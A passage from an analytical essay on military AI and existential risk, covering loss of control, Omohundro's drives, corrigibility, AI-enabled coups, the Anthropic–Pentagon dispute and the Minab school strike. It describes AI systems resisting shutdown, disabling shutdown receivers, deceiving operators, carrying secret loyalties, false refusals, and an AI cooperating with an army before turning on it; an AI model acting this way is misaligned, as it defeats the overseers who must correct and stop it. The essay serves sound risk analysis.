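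A complete ban on military AI would therefore leave most of the race to build advanced AI untouched, because OpenAI, Google and their Chinese competitors would still compete for customers. The ban would instead affect how soon AI systems move from the laboratory into weapons and command posts. That timing matters a great deal for the risk of nuclear escalation, but much less for the risk that a company loses control of its own model.

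The commercial and military AI races affect each other. Armed forces that adopt each new model within a month take on any flaws left by a rushed release, and governments that see AI as the key to military power have a reason not to slow the companies down. The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by a supplier. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, so the refusal did little to keep AI out of those uses. A refusal by every leading company would be harder to get around, but competition for government contracts makes that difficult to arrange.

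## Losing control of AI systems that hold weapons

If an army builds a flaw into an AI system with access to weapons, that flaw may be much harder to undo than the same one in a chatbot that a company has rushed out and can usually withdraw. The worst case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system.

### Why an armed system would be harder to stop

The argument has six steps.

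1. An advanced AI system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers or operators never intended.
2. Armed forces give the system weapons, or influence over the people who fire them.
3. They keep its workings secret, so few outsiders can look for faults.
4. They run it on protected computers at several sites so that an enemy can't destroy it. The same precautions hinder anyone else who needs to switch it off.
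5. They instruct it to resist interference, because an enemy will try to jam it, deceive it or send it false orders. A faulty system might treat a genuine order to stop as an enemy trick.
6. An error or an unwanted aim therefore does more damage before anyone can correct it.

Steps 2 to 5 describe fairly ordinary military practice, so the main doubts are whether the first step is true and whether all the conditions will ever apply to one system. At present, the conditions mostly apply to different systems. A drone that hunts for radars is armed but can do little else, while the language model behind the false report on the Chinese ship had much broader abilities but fired no weapons. The argument becomes stronger as armies combine the two kinds of system.

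A malfunction could also trigger a loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect AI systems to malfunction occasionally even if researchers solve alignment. They recommend focusing on what people can decide now: where to use a system, what it can affect, and what it may do without approval. They count military use as a high-stakes setting and advise giving a system only the access its task requires.

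Stix and colleagues also separate three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. An armed system that attacked the wrong country could well be a case of bounded loss of control. The six steps leave out how such an attack would lead to strict loss of control.

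### From missile defence to self-defence

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013; published in a journal in 2014), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable autonomous systems would normally have dangerous aims unless their designers took great care to prevent it. Military and economic competition both favour systems that act without waiting for people. Omohundro thought this pressure was strongest in war, where people die if a missile defence reacts too slowly.

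His example is Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. Each interception took two missiles at $50,000 each, while many of the incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and were likely to land harmlessly in a field. If interceptions always worked, the software should fire only when

p × H > $100,000,

where p is the chance that the rocket hits something and H is the cost of the harm. A 2% chance of $10 million in damage comes to $200,000, so that rocket is worth stopping. The rule is a simple case of maximising expected utility, which means giving every possible outcome a score and choosing the action with the best average score. Omohundro expects designers to build systems that come as close to this ideal as their computers allow, because lives depend on the choices.

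Such a system would acquire subgoals nobody gave it, which Omohundro calls drives. He imagines a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. It can't win any after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If its owner keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the owner, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. More money and computing power would help it win, so it also has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. Omohundro describes further drives to use resources efficiently and to self-improve. He says a system will follow these drives unless something explicitly counteracts them.

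Omohundro expects a self-protective drive to lead AI systems to harden themselves physically, store their data in several places, and guard against intrusion and deception. Armies want the same protections in their equipment. A misaligned military system might therefore have them from the day it entered service, whereas a civilian one would have to acquire them against its owners' wishes.

But Iron Dome is a poor example of a system with drives. It weighs costs and benefits only to choose which rockets to shoot at. It does not plan for its own future, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. Omohundro accepts that weaker systems may be unable to act on their drives at first. To behave like the chess robot, a system needs general planning ability and freedom to act, and missile defence requires neither. Language models are much better at general planning, but their makers do not give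 them a single explicit score to maximise, so it is less clear that they would behave like the robot.

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro proposes starting with limited systems and proving mathematically that they will stay within certain bounds. They would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down reliably under specified conditions. People would then use them to help build more powerful systems, with new proofs at each stage. Omohundro acknowledges that harmful systems, without safety limits, can be more aggressive and use their resources more efficiently, so a safe system needs more resources to match them. This makes the strategy difficult to follow in war, because an army that expected to face unrestrained systems would have a reason to loosen the restraints on its own.

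### Military power as a means to almost any goal

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger add military power to Omohundro's list of convergent AI goals. They argue that a self-improving system would seek it if its goals covered the whole Earth or required it to survive for a long time. Such a system would come into conflict with governments, rival research teams, other AI systems and owners who could switch it off, and it would need a way to defeat them. They use "military" broadly, to cover anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, including hacking.

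Even a benevolent system that wanted to protect everyone from a worse one would first need the power to stop it, and might accept some deaths in the process. If it refused to compete, it would lose to a system that was willing to.

Much of this depends on rivals being similar in strength, since a system far ahead of all others might win with little violence. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random moments over one year, the first two would be about eight hours apart, though they admit that most teams were not trying to build general AI. With five serious competitors, the same assumption gives an average gap of about two months. Nobody knows whether the leader could improve itself fast enough to pull decisively ahead in that time.

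Their most important point for military AI is that a system could get weapons by cooperating with its owners, without having to escape and steal them. If it rebelled early, it would have to fight its creators while trying to improve itself, whereas cooperating would give it their help. The owners most interested in gaining power over the outside world, they argue, would probably be armed forces or people who think like them. An army would willingly give the AI weapons, and the AI could turn on the army after they had won together.

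Turchin and Denkenberger also warn that people could use a perfectly aligned system to try to take over the world. Better alignment with the owners would not prevent such a catastrophe, because the cause would be misuse rather than loss of control.

The argument is much weaker for systems with limited goals. A program that has to keep a fleet supplied until Friday gains nothing from conquering the world. But military goals are often open-ended. The goal "prevent any attack on the country" has no end date, and almost anyone abroad might count as a future threat, so a system that followed it literally would have some of the incentives that Turchin and Denkenberger describe.

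Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges the assumption that an AI system would want to improve itself. A system that built a more capable version of itself would face the same danger that people face from AI, because the new version might have different aims and get rid of the old one. Turchin and Denkenberger had already noticed this problem and suggested that the system would first have to develop its own theory of AI safety. Salib's objection is a good argument against the scenario of a single system improving itself in secret. It is less reassuring about armed forces, because companies will keep building stronger models and armies will keep installing them, regardless of the current model's aims.

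### Would a superintelligent system need an army's weapons?

Some people doubt that keeping AI away from weapons would achieve much, because a superintelligent system could perhaps invent its own or persuade people to hand theirs over. A commenter on Aguirre's post about autonomous weapons expected that a treaty on them would not meaningfully improve how companies develop general AI, and feared that it would use up goodwill needed for other global rules.

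Proponents reply that access to weapons lowers the ability an AI system would need to cause a catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that an early self-improving system would not yet be superintelligent and would be short of time, so it would favour crude plans such as provoking a nuclear war. They also report computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that an AI system would be unlikely to build a visible army and would more probably seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small, perhaps biological.

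A list from RAND helps to show how much access would matter. Writing in Scientific American, a member of the RAND team that studied extinction set out four things an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that would do it, such as nuclear launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
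- the ability to keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed.

"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, concludes that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. A system lacking any one of these would fail. Military use could supply much of the control over physical systems. It might also make deception easier, since armed forces already work in secret and their members are used to acting on orders they can't check. It would not give a system the aim of causing extinction, and it would do little to help one survive without the people who run power stations and repair computers.

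Suppose a system already has the aim, and the other three conditions are independent and equally likely. If armed forces gave it full control of the necessary weapons, the second condition would certainly be met. The invented percentages below show how the effect of this changes with the system's ability.

| Chance of meeting each condition | Chance of meeting all three | Chance if it already controls the weapons | Increase |
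|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| 99% | 97% | 98% | 1 point |

The sceptics are right that access to weapons makes little difference to an extreme superintelligence, which could achieve nearly anything without it. For a weak system, access multiplies the chance of extinction by ten, but that chance remains small. Access matters most for systems between these extremes. If AI improves gradually, systems will spend some time in that middle range, and keeping them away from weapons during that time would be worthwhile even if it gave no protection later. If AI improves very suddenly, that period could be too short to matter.

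AI systems with access to weapons can also cause disasters well short of extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger divide military AI into strategic planning, control of forces, nuclear warning and retaliation, weapons design, and cyberweapons, and argue that each could fail catastrophically even if the AI never improves itself. They suggest that autonomous weapons may be the safest part of military AI, citing Bogosian, who argued in 2017 against campaigns to stop them.

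*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating the danger from superintelligence. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. People can therefore lose control when AI disrupts something they depend on, even if no AI system takes over. An army whose software had scrambled its communications would have lost control in this sense. But the paper accepts that such losses have long been possible, so the definition is too broad to identify which ones would threaten humanity's survival.

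Keeping AI away from weapons is harder to define when the weapons are cyberweapons. According to MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) consider autonomous military cyber agents the most urgent threat from military AI. These programs would plan and carry out attacks on their own, copy themselves and spread their work across many computers, and they would not have to be superintelligent. An army can lock an AI system out of a missile launcher, but a cyber agent is itself the weapon, so the main safeguard is not to build it, or at least not to release it.

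### Are armies more careful than companies?

Armed forces have long experience of controlling dangerous things and the people who handle them. The United States requires at least two people to take part in launching a nuclear missile, so that one disloyal or unstable officer can't do it alone. A cautious user of AI would likewise assume that any system might be untrustworthy. Companies, by contrast, often give a new model to millions of customers at once. On this view, an advanced system might be safer under military control than released commercially.

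The nuclear rules are unusually strict, though, and most military software operates under much looser ones. The nuclear rules also rely on two people being unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time, but two copies of the same AI model might do so.

War could also weaken whatever caution armies have in peacetime. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. The paper describes three ways such wars might increase the expected harm from losing control of AI systems.

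Pressure to deploy may lead a government that is losing a war to accept an AI system it can't fully control, if making the system safer would delay it or reduce its performance. Kempkey and colleagues call this plausible but highly conditional. They acknowledge that war might instead make commanders more wary of unpredictable systems, because a failure in battle can be disastrous.

Wars might also lead governments to give AI systems more access and authority. In a fragile state that has been fighting for years, AI might replace missing officials and officers in intelligence and decision-making, leaving fewer people able to notice or overrule a mistake. If the AI helped officials instead of replacing them, human oversight might weaken only slightly, or even improve.

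Finally, a loss of control would be harder to spot and contain in a war zone. Outsiders might not see the problem, or might be unable to tell whether an AI system had caused it. Even if they could, perhaps nobody would have the legal authority and safe access to shut the system down. Kempkey and colleagues consider this the most speculative of the three, and note that satellite images and AI-assisted monitoring might make war zones easier to observe.

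The paper also covers escalation to great-power war and catastrophic terrorism, and it treats loss of control as the most speculative of its topics. It gives no numerical estimate for loss of control, because one would look more precise than it was, and presents it as a subject for further research. All three mechanisms also depend on smaller states or armed groups obtaining highly capable AI. The paper gives reasons to think war could make people more likely to deploy AI that they can't adequately control, but it does not measure whether war has done so.

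The weapons involved would often be limited too. A militia's AI system might control drones and mortars, which would add little to the system's chance of causing extinction. India and Pakistan are an important exception, since both have nuclear weapons and the paper counts a war between them as a lesser conflict.

### What researchers have observed so far

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the experimental evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They then combined the scores into a verdict on each property.

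| Property | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Carrying out plans with little supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning an aim that suits its training but not its later use | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training scores it | Weakly plausible |
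| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to get a result | Weakly plausible |

A property is rated "weakly plausible" when some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. No study was good enough to justify a stronger rating in favour of any property.

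The review establishes that models have shown worrying behaviour in experiments. Strategic deception has the broadest support. Six of seven assessments pointed towards it, although the reviewers rated two of those six as speculative. In one study of 16 major models, some acted to avoid being shut down. But that experiment made a harmful act the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given or playing a role. Researchers do not know how often such behaviour would appear without strong prompting, or whether the properties would combine in one system during real use.

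The verdicts also depend on how strict the judges are. The review estimates that stricter judges would call six of the eight properties speculative, while more generous ones would raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". Only the verdict on situational awareness could change direction.

Uuk and colleagues favoured influential papers, which probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because striking results attract more attention than null results. However, researchers can't responsibly create realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour, so strong evidence may never be available in advance. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Kempkey and colleagues cite two security incidents in 2026, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute and by OpenAI, as recent cases of loss of control.

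Weak experimental results do not refute the theory either, since the drives might appear only in more capable systems. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 mathematical proof that, for most reward functions, the best strategy for an agent trained by rewards involves seeking power by keeping its options open. But the proof concerns ideal behaviour, which real training may not produce.

None of the 19 studies tested an AI system that controlled real weapons. The closest evidence comes from simulations such as those by Xu and colleagues, in which some agents took catastrophic actions against orders. Military systems may share the weaknesses of other AI, as Fujimoto and Benz expect. But a weapon with a narrow task may lack some of them, and a military version of a general model may have different training and safeguards.

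The review also leaves out what researchers call passive loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer oversee those decisions effectively. The usual causes are competition and growing trust in the technology, and armed forces are exposed to both. An army could lose control in this way even if its AI systems had never deceived anyone or resisted an order.

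## Whether military AI can stay answerable to its makers

Another argument against military AI is that an AI system is safe only while it stays answerable to its creators, who know how they trained it and are best placed to notice and correct a fault. An army takes control of the system from them, runs it on secret networks and gives it orders they never see. On this view, military use ends the accountability that keeps AI safe, so anyone worried about human survival should oppose it.

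The argument works only if "answerable" keeps one meaning from beginning to end. It has at least four:

- People can stop the system or correct it.
- The system does what its operators tell it to do.
- Someone can explain why it acted as it did.
- Some person can fairly take the blame for what it does.

A drone that hunts for enemy radars and has no radio link fails the first test, because nobody can call it back after launch. But it does what its crew set it to do, an engineer could explain its choices from a short list of rules, and the officer who launched it is plainly responsible. If the manufacturer adds a radio link and replaces the rules with a program that learned from a million images, the results nearly reverse. The crew can stop the drone, but nobody can fully explain why it picked one truck over another.

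| Weapon | Can people stop it? | Does it follow orders? | Can anyone explain its choices? | Can someone answer for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic gun against missiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the captain |
| Radar-hunting drone with no radio link | Not after launch | Yes, those given before launch | Yes | Yes, the officer who launched it |
| Drone with learned targeting and a radio link | Yes, while the link works | Usually | Only in part | Disputed |
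| Robot troops that obey only a president | Only the president can | Yes | Perhaps | In law, but perhaps nobody could enforce it |

Like rifles, these weapons don't have to remain under their manufacturers' control. Armies have always bought weapons whose makers had no further say in their use, so anyone making this argument has to explain why AI should be treated differently. One fair reason is that nobody writes out the behaviour of a learned system line by line, so some faults appear only in use, and the developers may be the only people who can remove them. This is a good reason to keep developers involved in testing and repair, but a much weaker reason to give them authority over what an army does with a working system.

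### Stopping a system that has a goal

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by those entitled to order it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) also requires that the system not deceive or manipulate its operators, that it repair its safety mechanisms or at least report that they have failed, and that it pass the same disposition on to any system it builds.

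This is hard to arrange in a system that maximises a score, like Omohundro's chess robot. Suppose a patrol drone scores 10 for finishing its patrol and 0 for shutting down on command, and there is a 30% chance that the command will come. If it leaves its receiver on, its average score is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

If a military AI scores 10 for completing its mission and less for shutting down on command, it has a reason to disable the receiver that picks up the command. Raising the score for shutting down to 12 gives it a reason to provoke the command instead. If both scores are 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken receiver. Soares and colleagues examined several ways of adjusting the scores and found none that met all their requirements. Like Omohundro's argument, this result does not carry over directly to language models.

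A military system also has to reject false orders from an enemy, and codes only partly solve that problem. They can show that an order came from the right terminal, but not that the person using it has any right to give the order, since a mutinous general would also have valid codes.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what the phrase means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed two conditions for such control.

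The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, soldiers who put up their hands give an attacker a strong reason to stop, so a weapon that cannot recognise surrender fails the condition wherever surrender is likely, even if a person activated it.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for the outcome. An officer who approves targets from a list without knowing how the software compiled it does not meet this condition, but an engineer or a senior commander might.

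On this account, control doesn't depend on a human taking the last action before an attack. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles on the open sea could satisfy both conditions, while a missile that an officer launches by hand could satisfy neither. The account is therefore more useful than a rule that only requires a human to press a button. It is also harder to check, because an inspector can see whether a weapon has a button but not whether its user understands the weapon. The conditions also don't settle whose reasons the system should follow when the designer, the commander and the government disagree.

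### When nobody is to blame

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted.

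Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Neither the programmers nor the commander chose this attack. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its behaviour depends on the commander's orders. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each such death, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

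Many philosophers reply that the commander is responsible. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. They decide whether to send it, and a person who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible for the harm it does. Sparrow anticipated this reply and granted that officers already accept responsibility for shells that go astray, but he thought it would become unfair to hold them responsible for machines that really choose their own targets.

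In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) argue instead that the main question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, for example between soldiers and civilians. Engineers accept a small chance that a bridge will collapse, and if a bridge that meets a reasonable standard does collapse, there may be no one to blame. A weapon could likewise have a tolerable failure rate. If it exceeded that rate, the people who licensed or fielded it would be at fault, so the public has a duty to regulate its design.

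Sparrow's argument also applies only to a narrow range of machines, those independent enough to relieve people of responsibility but not enough to bear it themselves. Most current weapons choose from a list of target types that somebody gave them, so they are probably not independent enough to qualify.

The responsibility gap matters for human survival mainly because it affects how commanders behave before a catastrophe, since nobody would be left to assign blame after an extinction. Commanders who expect to escape punishment because "the software did it" may take more risks, while a rule that held them liable whatever the software did would make them more careful. Although the gap is a serious moral objection to some weapons, it is a fairly minor part of the existential case.

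### A weapon that can refuse

Aguirre raises a dilemma about obedience in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. Suppose a commander gives an illegal order. If the weapon can refuse, its makers accept some risk of "incorrigible and intransigent" weapons that also refuse legitimate orders. If it cannot refuse, an officer who plans an atrocity no longer has to find soldiers willing to commit it.

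Separating refusal from resistance resolves part of the dilemma. A drone can decline to fire and still let its operators switch it off, inspect it or send a person in its place. Such a drone would remain corrigible in the sense that matters most for loss of control. The danger comes from a machine that acts against its commanders to prevent an order, by locking them out or shooting at them. So a designer could make refusing to act the only thing a weapon may do on its own judgement.

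False refusals are a bigger obstacle. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the weapon refuses 90% of unlawful orders but also 1% of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse on average about 100 lawful ones and 0.9 unlawful ones, so more than 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. Any army at war would soon turn the feature off, and many people might die if a missile defence wrongly refused to fire.

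Designers could limit refusals to flagrant cases, such as an order to fire on a crowd in the country's own capital. That would reduce mistakes but let subtler crimes through. An enemy might exploit these refusals by hiding soldiers in crowds, as some already do against human opponents. Aguirre notes a related conflict. An army wants its weapons to be predictable to their users, but an enemy can exploit a weapon it can predict.

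Human refusal is not very reliable either. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, and only a few refused to take part. A weapon that refused flagrantly unlawful orders half the time might do better than some units. However, the army that owns the weapon could retrain it or install a more obedient model, so this safeguard would do little to stop unlawful orders from anyone with the power to remove it.

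### Obedient machines and the seizure of power

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government, but members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the protection such refusals provide. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, but a small group might need hardly anyone if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials.

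They describe three ways this could come about. A head of state could insist that military AI be loyal to him personally, so that it followed his orders even when they broke the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that testers failed to detect, and later versions might inherit it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI good enough at planning, hacking and weapons design to outmatch everyone else.

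As Turchin and Denkenberger also warned, a takeover of this kind does not require the AI to have misaligned aims. A perfectly obedient system could help bring about a permanent dictatorship.

A secret loyalty is also a problem for the claim that AI must answer to its makers, because the makers would be the ones able to create it. If every armed system in a country deferred to the company that trained it, the head of that company, or one well-placed employee, would have extraordinary power. To limit what the makers can do, Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and military systems that follow the law and do not answer to any single person.

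It's hard to say how near the danger is. Ukraine's drones still need pilots, mechanics and people to deliver the batteries, who could all refuse to join a coup. But successful coups have often used a small part of an army while the rest stood aside, so plotters would not have to automate the whole army. A coup would come closest to an existential catastrophe in a country far ahead in AI, because its new rulers could use that lead abroad.

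### Five candidates

Engineers know the most about how a system fails, but nobody elected them, and they may know nothing about war. The company that employs them can withhold a product, but it wants contracts and may be sold. A commander needs weapons that work in battle, but is also the person who would be restrained if a weapon refused an order. The state has the legal authority to use force, but in practice "the state" may mean whichever officials hold the access codes. The public has the best claim to set the limits, but it can act only through elections, legislatures and courts, and secrecy keeps it from learning much.

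Military AI should answer to different people for different purposes. Engineers should be able to report a fault and have someone fix it, commanders should decide on attacks within the law, and legislatures should decide what the law permits. No one should be able to remove the AI's limits alone, just as no single American officer can launch a nuclear missile. The makers have an important role in this arrangement, but the claim that AI must answer to them above all is wrong.

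### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, shows how little control a maker may have in practice. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the defence department has had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

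Those terms were purely contractual. Even before the dispute began, Anthropic had no direct technical control over Claude once the department was running it. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model the department is running. To change the model's behaviour, it would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use.

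In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might help an adversary sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Using the act would have treated the same company as essential to national security.

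Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

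Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, had denied the company a fair process and had no sound basis for the designation. The department had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

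Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making operations fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

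Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. The Pentagon had already stopped using Claude in early October, later than planned because so many systems contained the model, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article that relays a BBC report. Google, xAI and OpenAI have taken on more of the work. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes the technology chief of Palantir, a large military software supplier, as saying the change had no operational impact.

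Each side has a point about who should decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the government's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over lawful military uses. A country whose army had to ask a private firm's permission mid-battle would have a real problem. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the department, says Anthropic proposed something like this in December 2025, when its leaders said the department could call them for an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits. A limit that both sides sign in advance is also much less intrusive than a veto over particular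 attacks.

Anthropic's two limits rest on different kinds of authority. A developer is well placed to say that its model is too unreliable to choose whom to kill, and an army that ignores the warning takes a risk it may not understand. Whether the government should be able to conduct mass surveillance of its own citizens is a political question, on which engineers have no special standing. Anthropic answers that the law has not caught up with the technology, and until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few restraints available. Davidson and colleagues' worry about coups supports that answer somewhat, since surveillance and obedient weapons would both help someone seize power.

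Katsas's fear that a model could stop working is a legal version of the false-refusal problem. A mild case had already occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the US public health agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency suspected bad faith.

The dispute supports the premise that military use separates an AI system from its makers, but it gives little reason to expect that one maker's refusal will restrain an army that can buy from another.

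### Human approval and the school at Minab

Governments often answer worries about military AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. The US military said this about its war with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The worst known test of that assurance came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, when missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

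The deaths are well established, but the exact number is uncertain. A UN mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most reports say that more than 120 of the dead were children. By September the US military had not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

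AI's role in the strike is less clear. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that gathers intelligence and helps select targets. Claude was built into it at the time and helped sort and analyse information. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg also spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, summarises those findings, but its headline overstates them because AI was only one of several causes they named. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

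Nobody has publicly shown who approved the strike or what that person saw. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since US practice requires it, but he was giving an opinion. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A maker can hardly correct a fault in its model if it cannot find out whether the model contributed to the deaths of more than 100 children.

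Even if an officer approved the strike on the school, the approval alone would reveal little about how carefully anyone had checked the target. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about half an hour for each target. Planners may have checked many of the targets long before the war, so these figures don't show that anyone rushed the decision on the school.

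The information available to the officer matters even more than the time. Petrov could compare his satellite alarm with ground radar. An officer who saw only the old images the software had used would have had nothing to compare them with, and another hour might not have helped. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, such a strike would fail on tracking, because nothing in the process responded to the fact that the building was a school. It might also fail on tracing if the officer did not know how old the images were.

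The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish would call this officer's position a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. A formal approval closes the responsibility gap on paper, since there is always a name on the order, but it may not identify the people who cut the staff or let the images go out of date.

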